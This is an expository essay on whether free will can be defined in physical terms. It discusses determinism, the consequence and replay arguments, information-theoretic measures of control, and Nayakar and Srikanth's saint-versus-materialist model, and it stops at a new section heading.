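# Defining free will in physical terms: the conflict between freedom and control

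## What would a physical definition of free will have to do?

Free will is the power people ordinarily believe they have when they choose one course of action and think they could have chosen another. Philosophers and theologians have argued for more than two thousand years over whether anyone has this power, and physicists joined the argument because of the apparent element of chance in quantum mechanics. They have never agreed on what "free will" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2005) describes it as a capacity of rational agents to choose among alternatives, and describes the dispute as one over which capacity that is.

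Nayakar and Srikanth (2014), in *Gödel, Tarski, Turing and the conundrum of free will*, try to address free will in terms that a physicist could use. They start by asking what free will is, whether it exists in the world, whether it is compatible with the laws of physics and, if it exists, what its basis in the brain is. In their view, answering each question depends on the answers to the ones before it. For example, introspection suggests that people could have acted differently, but they warn that without a definition of free will, that feeling may well be illusory.

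In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Ted is watching football when he feels thirsty and gets up to fetch a beer, though he believes he could have stayed on the sofa. Suppose a brain scanner picks up a pattern that always appears a second before Ted gets up. Someone who thinks a free act must have no earlier cause will count the pattern as evidence against Ted's freedom. Someone who thinks a free act is one that flows from the person's own wishes may see only a wish at work. The recording can't settle which meaning they should adopt, so they have to choose one before they can use the recording as evidence.

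Neuroscientists can find out how Ted's brain settles on the beer without defining free will, and physicists can study whether the laws of nature leave room for chance. But they need a definition to say that their results bear on free will.

### States, laws and chance

Physicists describe a system by its state, which is a complete specification of how the system is at one moment. For a billiard ball on an ideal table, the state is its position and velocity. A dynamical law is a rule that takes the state at one moment and gives what comes next. Nayakar and Srikanth write this as

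ψ(t+1) = L(ψ(t)),

where ψ(t) is the state at time t and L is the law. Applying L again to the result gives the state one step later, and so on for as long as one likes.

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the whole world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. The thesis has to cover the whole world because events outside a smaller region can affect what happens in it. The state of Ted's living room at kick-off does not fix that he will reach the fridge, since his phone may ring with terrible news. The larger scale also shows why determinism worries people. Ted's thirst and his fond memories of other Saturdays look like good reasons for fetching a beer, and hardly like threats to his freedom. But his freedom does seem threatened if the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, already entails that he will fetch it.

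Lumen Learning's *Freedom of the Will* defines indeterminism as the denial of determinism. If indeterminism is true, the same past and the same laws allow more than one future.

Determinism is distinct from fatalism and predictability, though people often confuse it with both. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen whatever anyone does, so that Ted would end up with the beer even if he tried to avoid it. Determinism doesn't imply this, because Ted's wanting the beer may be part of how the past causes him to fetch it. Determinism and predictability can also each hold without the other, though many writers have treated them as one thing since the French mathematician Laplace described an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the entire future. On a billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle, two almost identical shots follow very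 different paths after a few collisions, so a tiny error in measuring the initial shot ruins the forecast even though the laws are deterministic. Ted's friends, on the other hand, may predict his Saturday beer with great success whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic.

The standard example of indeterminism is radioactive decay. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, even the fullest possible description of a radium atom gives only the probability that it will decay within a given span of time. The Born rule is the general way to calculate such probabilities. A quantum state assigns each possible outcome of a measurement a number called an amplitude, and the rule squares the size of that number to get the probability. If two outcomes have amplitudes of size 0.6 and 0.8, their probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) treats this rule as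 the important contribution of quantum mechanics to the free will debate, because it provides a concrete case of fundamental indeterminism. If a law of this type covered Ted, the state of the world at kick-off might give him a 64 per cent chance of fetching the beer, without settling whether he does.

Physics has not established that the world is indeterministic, however. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, is normally deterministic. Chance enters only if some further process interrupts it during a measurement, and some interpretations have no such process. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm also constructed a deterministic theory that matches the predictions of standard non-relativistic quantum mechanics, although nobody has yet extended it satisfactorily to all of particle physics. If a definition makes Ted's freedom depend on real chance, then whether he is free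 depends partly on an open question in physics.

### The main positions

Compatibilists hold that Ted can have free will even if determinism is true. Nayakar and Srikanth explain that, on this view, a person may choose freely even when an all-knowing being has foreseen the choice. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will*, cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of the professional philosophers who responded called themselves compatibilists.

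Incompatibilists believe that we can't have free will if determinism is true. Some of them, called libertarians (unrelated to the political doctrine), believe that we do have free will and conclude that determinism is false. Hard determinists accept determinism and conclude that Ted's sense of having had a free choice is at best an illusion.

These labels don't define free will, since two compatibilists can agree that Ted is free in a deterministic world but disagree about what his freedom consists in. The labels are also imprecise. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that most compatibilists accept quantum mechanics, so determinism can hardly be what matters to them. He redefines compatibilism as the belief that free will is possible in a universe governed by any impersonal mathematical laws, with or without chance.

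A more radical group doubts the concept itself. The philosopher Galen Strawson has argued that for Ted to be truly responsible for fetching the beer, he would have to be responsible for the character and desires that led him to fetch it. He would have to have chosen those for reasons he had also chosen, and so on without end. If the argument works, true responsibility is impossible whatever physicists discover. Yet Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, observes that the experience of choice gives many people a conviction of absolute responsibility that no argument disturbs. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, quoted in the reference article *Peter van Inwagen*, has worried that the concept may be incoherent, because there are seemingly unanswerable arguments that free will is incompatible with determinism and equally strong ones that it is incompatible with indeterminism. This is the most serious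 possibility for anyone seeking a physical definition, because a failure to find one would then be due to a fault in the concept, not a lack of ingenuity.

### What makes a definition physical

A definition is physical if it uses only states, laws, probabilities, computations or observable behaviour. For example, one could propose that Ted's choice is free if the state of the world at kick-off, together with the laws, gave it a probability strictly between zero and one. This proposal may be bad, but it is physical. Anyone who knew the state and the laws could apply it without first deciding what "choosing" means or whether Ted deserves blame.

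Nayakar and Srikanth informally introduce free will as, roughly, "the power to choose one alternative from many". Like a dictionary definition, this would help someone learning English, but it is little use here because it leaves "power" and "choose" unexplained. It doesn't settle whether Ted had the power to stay on the sofa if the state of the world in 1900 already entailed that he would get up. It is also too broad. List notes that one can describe a thermostat as a rudimentary agent that "chooses" to switch on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold. He rejects the idea that thermostats have free will, but he needs further conditions to exclude them.

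A third approach defines free will by its moral role. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers typically understand free will as the kind and degree of control that people need in order to deserve blame or praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) reports that some go further and define it as the strongest control condition that moral responsibility requires, "whatever that turns out to be". This approach ties the term to something clearly important. If Ted has promised to drive his daughter home, he can be blamed for drinking his beer, and it is reasonable to ask how much control he needed for the blame to be fair. But the definition leaves open what that control consists of, so a physical account might still have to explain it. The definition also excludes cases that others want to include, such as great apes, which List thinks plausibly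 have free will although they largely lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires.

Scientists often replace a loose idea with an exact one, a procedure the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one in its intended uses, fruitful for further theory and, once it meets those conditions, as simple as possible. In this way "warm" led to "warmer than" and then to a temperature in degrees. Carnap allowed considerable departures from the old usage where they were useful, as when biologists stopped classing whales as fish. The whale example is a partial exception to the order in which Nayakar and Srikanth place their questions, because the needs of research helped to settle the definition of "fish", and something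 similar could happen with free will.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when stated precisely. Strawson's objection has more force for free will than for warmth, because whether we call a person free, unlike whether we call something warm, can affect whether we hold that person responsible. Someone who asks whether Ted is free and receives a number may reasonably doubt that it answers the question.

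Aaronson's model for replacing the question of free will is Alan Turing, who set aside "Can machines think?" and asked whether a digital computer could do well in an imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Aaronson proposes that a good replacement question must capture enough of the original that its answer would be hard to ignore. It must also be precise enough that people can see what experiment or theorem would count as progress.

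### Five requirements

These considerations, together with the cases that recur in the literature, suggest five requirements for a physical definition.

1. It must not count mere noise as free will. A radium atom decays at a moment that nothing earlier fixed, and it has chosen nothing.
2. It must not count compulsion. Ted, now an alcoholic who has sworn to stop, walks to the fridge because he cannot hold himself back.
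3. It must give a reasoned verdict on two equally predictable people of opposite character. Nayakar and Srikanth's example is a saint who always acts generously and a materialist, in the sense of someone devoted to possessions, who always acts selfishly.
4. It must make clear what observation would bear on it. If Ted is free only when no machine could forecast his choices, then a machine that forecast them would count against his freedom.
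5. It must capture something that people cared about under the name. "Ted is free if he weighs more than fifty kilograms" is exact and easy to check, and nobody would recognise free will in it.

The five requirements are working tests, and a thoughtful person could reject any of them. The first has wide support. Aaronson accepts that the merely probabilistic unpredictability of an atom has nothing to do with what most people would call freedom, and *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) argues that defining free will as unpredictability misses the sense of control and deliberate choice. Yet some work on the foundations of physics uses "free will" in the way the first requirement forbids. The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen proved what they called the free will theorem, which says roughly that if experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of all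 past information, then so are the responses of certain particles. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) states that, on this theorem, the particles have free will too. That is consistent as a technical usage, but it gives up the distinction between Ted and the atom.

Compulsion is hard to exclude because it may lie inside the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Luke, an agoraphobic whose fear prevents him even from choosing to go outside. It may still be true that he would go out if he chose to, so a definition that tests only whether his body would obey his choice will wrongly count him as free. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, seems to have accepted that an irresistible desire can produce a self-determined act, so he would have seen less need for the second requirement. Most compatibilists today find it unacceptable to count such acts as self-determined.

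The third requirement allows a definition to count both people as free, or neither, or only the saint, provided that it gives a reason that would apply to other cases. According to Nayakar and Srikanth, intuition favours the saint. List's own habits suggest another answer. He dislikes alcohol and orders a soft drink every time he goes to a restaurant. His friends can predict the order, but he sees no reason to conclude that he had no choice.

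Some philosophers hold that belief in free will is reasonable without independent evidence, much as belief in an external world might be, and they will not feel bound by the fourth requirement, which concerns observation. Those who accept the requirement face a difficulty. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued from mathematical results about chaotic systems that some processes fit deterministic and indeterministic descriptions equally well, however many observations anyone makes. Others dispute his conclusion. If he is right about even some of the processes in Ted's brain, a definition that depends on whether those processes are deterministic may be exact but impossible to apply. Aaronson sees a similar obstacle to showing that a decision was really Ted's. A sceptic could always attribute it to God or an impersonating demon, and Aaronson knows of no observation that would prove the sceptic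 wrong.

The fifth requirement is the vaguest, because people have cared about several things under the name "free will", including moral responsibility and not being controlled by the distant past. Revisionists, who think the everyday idea of free will is mistaken and needs reform, would interpret this requirement loosely.

List thinks the whole project is mistaken, because free will belongs only to the level at which people explain one another as agents with beliefs, aims and options, and shouldn't be sought among physical states. But he also offers a test, which asks whether explaining a system as an agent that makes choices is clearly better than explaining it without mentioning choice. The test compares how well rival explanations fit what the system does. Since observable behaviour counts as physical in the broad sense used above, his account can be judged by the same five requirements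 as the others.

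## Why do freedom and control pull against each other?

A definition that excludes noise has to tie Ted's choice to something about Ted, such as his thirst or his plans for the evening. A definition that excludes compulsion has to leave him some way of not making that choice. The tighter the tie, the harder it is to see what way he has left. *Uncomputability and free will*, another paper by Nayakar and Srikanth, turns this difficulty into an argument with four steps:

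1. An agent faces several possibilities and picks one of them by some mechanism.
2. The mechanism is either deterministic or it is not.
3. If it is deterministic, the agent has no real choice, and so no free will.
4. If it is not, the outcome is random, so the agent has no control, and again no free will.

The second step only applies the rule of logic that a statement is either true or false, so it is hard to dispute. The third and fourth are controversial, and philosophers have argued for both in much more detail.

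### If the past fixes the choice

The best-known defence of the third step is the consequence argument. Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, begins with facts he calls untouchable, which nobody can do anything about and nobody ever could have. Examples are that there were once dinosaurs, that magnets attract iron and that 317 is a prime number. A fact is untouchable only if no amount of knowledge or luck would have let anyone change it. If a safe stays shut because you don't know the combination, that fact is not untouchable, because you could have opened the safe with more knowledge or a lucky guess.

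He then proposes a rule. Writing Np for "it is an untouchable fact that p", the rule is:

from Np and N(if p, then q), infer Nq.

For example, Ted can do nothing about the fact that the last dinosaur died before he was born. He can also do nothing about the fact that, if the last dinosaur died before he was born, he has never seen a living one. So he can do nothing about never having seen a living dinosaur.

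Now suppose determinism is true. Let p be a complete description of the world ten million years ago, and let q be the statement that Ted fetches a beer this Saturday. Nobody can do anything about p. Given determinism, "if p, then q" follows from the laws of nature, and nobody can do anything about the laws or what follows from them. By the rule, nobody, including Ted, can do anything about q. The same reasoning works for any other action, so it covers everything anyone has ever done.

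The description of the past must not include facts about the future. If the state of the world ten million years ago included the fact that Ted would fetch a beer, the conclusion would follow without the laws. Van Inwagen (1975) therefore required that the state of the world at one time imply nothing, by logic alone, about its state at another.

The original argument also had a logical flaw, which Thomas McKay and David Johnson identified in 1996. Suppose a coin stays in Ted's pocket all evening. He could not have ensured that it landed heads, nor that it landed tails. But he could have made it land one way or the other by tossing it, and the original rule implied that he couldn't. Van Inwagen's mention of luck deals with this case, since a lucky toss would have produced heads. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, argues that van Inwagen's new version of the argument is logically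 valid, unlike the original.

If so, critics have to attack the premises. In *Ginet’s Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) sets these out in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. He assumes that if Ted did something he is able to do, any world that might then be actual would have the same laws as our world and share at least one momentary state with it. If determinism is true, our world is the only one that meets both conditions, so Ted can do nothing that would lead to any other. Van Inwagen accepts that these assumptions are substantial metaphysical claims, and he doesn't expect to convert people who reject them.

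One of those people was the philosopher David Lewis, whose reply is discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Free Will*. Lewis granted that if determinism is true and Ted had stayed on the sofa, some law of nature would have had to fail. But he denied that this gives Ted an incredible power. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light could break a law, whereas Ted could only do something ordinary which, had he done it, would have required a law to fail shortly beforehand. Van Inwagen has called Lewis's essay the finest ever written in defence of compatibilism, though he rejects its conclusion.

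To answer the consequence argument, compatibilists must therefore either reject a rule that looks obvious or accept that people have some say over the laws or the distant past, if only in a sense as weak as Lewis's. Van Inwagen himself warns against relying too heavily on what looks obvious. According to special relativity, a fly moving forward at 30 kilometres an hour inside an aeroplane travelling at 800 moves very slightly slower than 830 relative to the ground, even though 830 seems beyond doubt.

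### If nothing fixes the choice

Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (written under a pen name by the American philosopher Dickinson S. Miller), argues that a decision would not be any freer because it was undetermined. Suppose Ted decides to get up, but nothing in his wishes, habits or loyalties led to the decision. As far as his freedom is concerned, a "freakish demon" might as well have put it into his mind. It would be as if his legs had suddenly carried him somewhere he did not want to go.

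Hobart also thinks that libertarians undermine the praise and blame they hope to protect. When Ted brings back beers for everyone and his friends call him generous, they mean that his generosity produced the act. If the act came from nowhere, it doesn't show that he is generous, and he deserves no credit for it. Hobart leaves open whether determinism is true. He allows that there may be small undetermined swerves in what people do, but claims that any such swerve would make them less free.

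Libertarians can reply that they don't mean decisions that come from nowhere. Suppose that Ted wants a beer but also wants to see the penalty kick, and that the state of his brain gives him a 64 per cent chance of getting up. Whichever he does, he does it for a reason of his own. Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* describes the philosopher Laura Ekstrom's objection that arguments like Hobart's use "chance" in two senses. A chance event may be one whose probability, given the past and the laws, was less than one, or one that happens without intention or purpose. Ted's decision is a matter of chance in the first sense, but only the second clearly rules out free will. Hobart's demon seems to describe an undetermined twitch fairly well, but not Ted's choice between two things he wants.

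Van Inwagen gives a version of the argument in which the agent has reasons on both sides. Jane is agonising over whether to confess to John that she lied to him. A pulse of current in her brain is approaching a fork. If it goes left she will confess, and if it goes right she will stay silent. Someone who knew everything about her brain and the laws of physics could not predict which way it will go. Van Inwagen can't see how the pulse's path could be up to Jane. If she did something to make it go left, that outcome would no longer be undetermined, and if she did nothing, it would just happen.

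Van Inwagen sees this as a problem about freedom itself. In *Ginet's Principle* he defines free will as the ability to take each of two incompatible courses of action, and complains that other philosophers have ruined the term by adding requirements, such as that the act must originate in the agent. On his definition, Jane must be able to confess and also able to stay silent. It isn't enough that she might do either, and if the pulse is not up to her, it is hard to see how she can have both abilities.

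*Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (Allori and Bricmont, 2025) presents a similar argument on behalf of hard determinists. Suppose Allori and Bricmont had a 40 per cent chance of typing one sentence and a 60 per cent chance of typing another. The future would be open, but the laws would govern which sentence appeared, and the two writers would have no control over the laws. This argument is hasty because it assumes that either the writer or the laws can control the sentence, but not both. If the laws also describe the writer's intentions, they may work through those intentions.

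In a paper from 2000, van Inwagen added the replay argument. In it, Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing determines which she will do. After she decides, God returns the universe to exactly its state just before the decision and lets it run again, a thousand times over. *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes his imagined results, in which Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Van Inwagen expects anyone watching to become convinced that the outcome of the next run is a matter of chance. Since the original decision was no different from the later ones, it must have been a matter of chance too.

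Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, points out that the watchers might see the proportion settle somewhere between zero and one, but that this is only one of three possible outcomes. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, explains why we can't assume it will happen. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers. If independent trials all have the same probability of success, the proportion of successes will almost certainly approach that probability as the number of trials grows. But the argument can't assume that Alice's lying has a probability, because that is part of what it is supposed to show. She might lie once, then tell the truth 9 times, then lie 90 times, then tell the truth 900 times. If this pattern continued, the proportion of lies would swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever, and nothing in the story makes this unlikely.

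Buchak's objection shows that the proportions need not settle, but the replays are troubling even if they don't. Alice's character, reasons and efforts up to the moment of decision are the same in every run, so nothing about her beforehand explains why she lied in one and told the truth in another.

Shabo sharpens this difficulty by comparing a decision with the output of a machine. Clara is deciding whether to accept a bet. Scientists have secretly implanted a device in her head that works half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals in her brain and uses a quantum process to make both decisions equally likely, so her decision seems no more up to her than a lottery draw. When it fails, her own deliberation happens to leave both decisions equally likely too. Shabo asks what makes the decision up to her in that case.

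A libertarian can answer that in the second case the decision came from Clara's own weighing of the bet. If she accepts, she does so because she hopes to double her money, and if she declines, she does so because she is afraid of losing it. That is a real difference from the scrambled case. Her reasons explain either decision once she has made it, but they don't explain why she made that one instead of the other. Much of the dispute is about whether control requires this further explanation. Shabo doesn't claim to prove that it does. He thinks it is enough that libertarians have found no convincing way to tell the two cases apart.

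### How much of an act comes from the intention?

A result from information theory, the field that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, makes the conflict more exact. Let X be what Ted does and W what he intends. The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain X is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of 0. Shannon's identity is

H(X) = I(X;W) + H(X|W).

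The mutual information I(X;W) is how much knowing the intention reduces the uncertainty about the act, and H(X|W) is the uncertainty that remains. If Ted's intentions cause his acts, we can read I(X;W) as the part of the uncertainty that he controls and H(X|W) as noise.

Suppose Ted intends to fetch a beer on a random half of Saturdays and intends to stay put on the other half. Let q be the probability that he does as he intends. The noise is −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q) bits, and control is 1 bit minus the noise.

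| Probability that the act matches the intention | Total uncertainty | Control | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In all three cases, a friend who knows nothing of Ted's intentions can only guess what he will do. But in the last case Ted always does what he intends, so his act is completely unpredictable to the friend and still completely under his control. *Uncomputability and free will* presents free will as close to a contradiction, because freedom suggests unpredictability and control suggests the opposite. The table removes that contradiction, since an act can be unpredictable to someone who lacks a piece of information and predictable to someone who has it. It also supports Hobart on one point, because any randomness between Ted's intention and his act directly reduces his control.

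The measure has limits. If Ted always did the opposite of what he intended, he would still score a full bit, because mutual information measures only how closely two things are related. If he intended to fetch a beer every Saturday and always did, he would score zero because there would be no uncertainty about what he would do, even though he would have stayed on the sofa had he intended to.

A greater difficulty is that the table takes Ted's intentions for granted. *Quantum randomness and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2010) imagines someone trying to show that the position of a hand, x, is under voluntary control by writing x = x(w), where w is an "intention variable". If the past fixes w, it also fixes the position of the hand. If nothing fixes w, the position is as random as w. If some deeper variable fixes w, the same question arises about that variable. Shannon's identity applies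 to w as it did to the act, and then to each deeper variable. Each time, it divides the uncertainty into a part that comes from something deeper and a part that comes from nothing. The paper concludes that free will seems undefinable in the ordinary language of physics, and tries to solve the problem by extending that language.

Hobart would have disagreed with them, because he thinks a free inner self behind a man's wishes would also need some way of deciding. He compares people who imagine such a self to villagers who nodded through a German pastor's explanation of a steam locomotive, then asked whether there wasn't a horse inside. For Hobart, Ted is his wishes and character, so an intention that comes from them is already his own. This ends the regress, but only if it doesn't matter that Ted's character also has causes. According to the consequence argument, it does matter, because those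 causes reach back to before he was born.

### Do probabilities leave room for freedom?

Nayakar and Srikanth also argue that a probabilistic law would restrict freedom in the long run, however open each single choice might be. They apply the law of large numbers to the agent's behaviour. Write μ for the average result that the probabilistic law predicts and X̄ₙ for the actual average over n choices. Then for any margin ε, however small,

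Pr(|X̄ₙ − μ| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

They call this "long-run determinism", and in *Uncomputability and free will* they describe a "probability pressure" against unusual sequences of choices.

Suppose a law gives Ted even odds of fetching a beer on each of 10,000 independent occasions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that his overall rate over n occasions differs from one half by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 2e^(−50), or about 4 in 10²². Ted is therefore practically certain to fetch between 4,500 and 5,500 beers, so he seems to have almost no chance of giving up drinking, even if he hoped to.

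But the law doesn't affect any particular choice. If Ted has fetched a beer 5,000 times in a row, the odds on the next occasion are still even. Every sequence of 10,000 choices is equally likely, including the one in which he never fetches a beer. Rates near one half are likely only because many more sequences have them. Over four Saturdays, for example, 6 of the 16 possible sequences contain exactly two beers and only 1 contains none.

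Mathematicians have extended the theorem to dependent choices with changing odds, which seems more realistic because whether Ted has a second beer may depend on whether he had a first. His overall rate will then stay close to the average of the odds that the law gave him on each occasion. But the argument does need a law that gives odds for every choice, and Buchak doubts that physics supplies one. Following the philosopher Alan Hájek, she notes that the Born rule gives the probability of a result if someone makes a measurement, but not the probability that anyone will decide to make it.

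Even with such a law, a stable frequency may describe Ted's choices without constraining them. In all three rows of the table above, he fetches a beer half the time. The law of large numbers holds whether his acts are unrelated to his intentions or always follow them, so it can't be what takes away his control.

The argument is stronger against a will that acts on the brain from outside physics. If the physical state of Ted's brain gives even odds and his intentions are not part of that state, his intentions can't change the odds without breaking the physical law that sets them. Nayakar and Srikanth accepted this in their 2010 paper. Such a will could bring about any single outcome the law allowed, but over time its interventions would show up as departures from the Born rule.

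People drew similar conclusions from crime and suicide statistics in the nineteenth century. In the 1830s the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet noticed that the number of murders in France hardly changed from year to year, and concluded that society prepares the crimes that individuals commit. The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle went further in 1857. London had between 213 and 266 suicides a year from 1846 to 1850, and Buckle inferred that in a given state of society a certain number of people must take their own lives.

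The "must" doesn't follow, because figures like Buckle's can arise without any quota that somebody has to fill. If a great many people each independently had a small chance of suicide, and the yearly total averaged 240, it would typically vary by about 15 in either direction. An insurer can likewise forecast next year's house fires quite well without the forecast causing any of them. Steady rates are good evidence that lasting social conditions influence what people do, but they don't show whether any one of those people could have acted differently.

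Suarez (2009), in *Quantum randomness can be controlled by free will*, accepts that the frequencies of quantum outcomes are fixed and looks for freedom in their order. Suppose a long series of quantum events must contain 53 per cent ones and 47 per cent zeros. A mind might arrange some of them to spell out a message, provided that uncontrolled outcomes later restored the balance. Suarez suggests that this rebalancing happens in the brain during sleep, especially rapid eye movement sleep. People would then need sleep partly because they act deliberately while awake.

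This works only if physics restricts only the overall frequency, as Suarez maintains. But for independent trials, the Born rule also gives the probability of every pair and every longer pattern. With even odds, a series that ran 0, 1, 0, 1 for 10,000 places would have exactly the right proportion of ones but would be extremely improbable, because about a quarter of adjacent pairs should be two ones. Ordinary messages and Ted's drinking also have patterns. A mind could go undetected only if its choices passed every test for randomness.

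Suarez's evidence comes from an experiment on pairs of photons in which the measuring devices moved so that each, in its own frame of reference, acted before the other. The correlations between the photons survived, and Suarez infers that something outside space and time produces them. Even if he is right about the photons, the experiment did not test whether anybody's intentions could influence the results. Nayakar and Srikanth add that his proposal does not resolve the dilemma, since one can still ask whether anything determines how the agent orders the outcomes.

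Suarez is more persuasive about the word "random". Sometimes it means that the past does not completely determine an event, and sometimes that the event lacks order and control. The dilemma's fourth step moves from the first meaning to the second, and that move needs an argument. The replay argument is the most serious attempt to supply one.

Anyone who wants to keep free will must therefore reject one of two premises. Compatibilists reject the premise that a determined choice is not a real choice, so they must explain in what sense Ted could have stayed on the sofa. Libertarians reject the premise that whatever is undetermined is random. Some of them hold that Ted himself causes his decision, rather than any event inside him, while Nayakar and Srikanth appeal to higher laws beyond those of physics. Van Inwagen sides with the libertarians because he is convinced that people have free will.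 But as Shabo reports, van Inwagen can't see what is wrong with the argument against an undetermined free choice.

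## Is a saint freer than an equally predictable materialist?

Suppose a beggar sits outside an office where a saint and a materialist work. The saint gives him money every morning and the materialist never does. After a few weeks he can predict them both, and each does exactly what they intend. Neither would have free will if it were unpredictability, and both would have it equally if control and predictability were enough. Nayakar and Srikanth think that intuitively only the saint is free, so they reject both definitions and look for something else that could explain the difference.

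No measure of predictability can distinguish the saint from the materialist. If we write each person's choice as a pair of probabilities, with giving first and keeping second, the saint's pair is (1, 0) and the materialist's is (0, 1). Both have an entropy of 0 bits. Any other measure that depends on how the probabilities are spread, but not on which option each belongs to, must also give the two people the same score, because swapping the names of the options turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) without changing the measure's value. The same is true of less reliable people. Someone who gives on 90 per cent of mornings and someone who gives on 10 per cent both have an entropy of 0.47 bits.

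Measuring control by mutual information also fails to distinguish the saint from the materialist, since it gives zero to anyone whose intention never varies. If the saint instead meant to keep the money one morning in ten, the materialist meant to give it away one morning in ten, and both always did as they meant, both would score 0.47 bits.

A definition of free will that counts the saint as freer must therefore either specify which option is good or take into account how the choice came about.

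### A good person and a good robot

In 2010 Nayakar and Srikanth tried to examine how the choice is made, using an earlier pair of characters. A "constantly good person" weighs a good and a bad alternative and uses free will to choose the good one. A "noble robot" is an algorithm that computes the moral value of each alternative and selects the good one. The two always act alike, so the goodness of their choices can't tell them apart. Nayakar and Srikanth concede that standard quantum mechanics can hardly do so either. Activity in the person's brain might suggest genuine moral judgement, but it could never prove that he was not some sort of noble robot.

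They then offer a theorem that the two differ when the description includes a mind as well as a body. In the robot, only the alternative with the value "good" triggers the switch that moves its limbs. They suppose that the person's brain first forms a quantum superposition, a single state in which both alternatives have an amplitude. The person's intellect then picks the good alternative, and the mind collapses the superposition to it. Because the bad alternative was also in the state, they conclude that the person "could have chosen otherwise but would not".

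This proves little, because Nayakar and Srikanth assume the difference from the start by giving only the person a mind that steers the collapse. The superposition adds nothing on its own. An engineer could build one into a robot, and Nayakar and Srikanth describe such a robot. A radium atom about to decay also has two alternatives in its state, and nobody thinks it could have chosen otherwise. The argument depends on whether the person's mind could have steered towards the bad act, and the theorem assumes that it could.

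The saint is no freer than the materialist in the 2010 account either. The intellect ranks the alternatives by "some norm", which need not be moral. If the norm is profit, the person is constantly greedy. Their brain also forms a superposition of giving and keeping, and they could have given the beggar money but would not, so they are exactly as free as the constantly good person.

### Guidance and constraint

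Two years later, in *Uncomputability and free will*, Nayakar and Srikanth proposed that free will is the power to choose against one's compulsions. They describe an agent as subject to two influences. Constraint consists of desires, instincts and emotional tendencies. Guidance comes from the agent's rational capacity to model the world and understand what each choice would lead to. A number α, between 0 and 1, represents how far the agent follows guidance when the two disagree. (In their view the power that α represents lies outside physics.)

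They write the model with matrices, but for two options it comes down to a weighted average. If guidance recommends giving and constraint recommends keeping, the agent's choice is

α(1, 0) + (1 − α)(0, 1) = (α, 1 − α).

So α is the chance of the good act. Nayakar and Srikanth apply this to a saint and to a character they call the Conscientious Criminal, who fully understands that crime is wrong but can't always overcome his criminal nature. They note that behaviour becomes predictable again when α is zero and drives alone determine it.

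| Agent | α | Chance of the good act | Entropy of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Conscientious Criminal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Someone ruled by drives | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The saint and the person ruled by drives are equally predictable but are at opposite ends of the scale, with the unpredictable criminal in the middle. Nayakar and Srikanth use these cases to answer both halves of the dilemma about choice. The saint is meant to show that a choice can be certain and still free. The criminal's vacillation is meant to show that randomness is a sign of a weak will rather than no will.

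The model handles compulsion well, since it gives Ted the alcoholic a low α, as it should. It also handles the radium atom, because α has no meaning for something that has no understanding to follow or ignore.

The materialist is harder to place, because everything depends on what his understanding recommends. Nayakar and Srikanth stipulate that the saint's understanding is ethical. But they describe guidance in general as covering the ethical, social and financial implications of a choice, and a materialist may have studied the financial implications with great care. Suppose he has concluded that he ought to keep every penny, and his greed urges the same. His choice is then

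α(0, 1) + (1 − α)(0, 1) = (0, 1),

whatever α may be. The beggar could watch him for forty years without learning whether he has an iron will or no will at all. He could learn nothing about the saint's will either, if the saint is warm-hearted by nature and enjoys giving.

Drives can also pull towards kindness. Suppose a landlord has decided that pity is a weakness and forces himself to evict a weeping tenant. He follows his understanding against a strong natural impulse, so his α is high, and on this model he is as free as any saint. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. If his conscience is the guidance and his affection the constraint, the best thing Huck does is a failure of free will. Perhaps his affection was itself a form of understanding, and a better one than his conscience, but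 then we are using our own moral judgement to decide which influence to call guidance.

Nayakar and Srikanth say that experiments can in principle estimate α. An experimenter would need occasions when the agent's guidance and drives conflict. For example, the materialist might long on some mornings to spend his savings on a sports car, although he has calculated that he will be richer if he waits. If he waits on 95 out of 100 such mornings, his α on those mornings is about 0.95. That figure applies to his dealings with the beggar only if a person has the same α in every situation, which is doubtful, since plenty of people can refuse a drink but not a cigarette.

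### A score for resisting temptation

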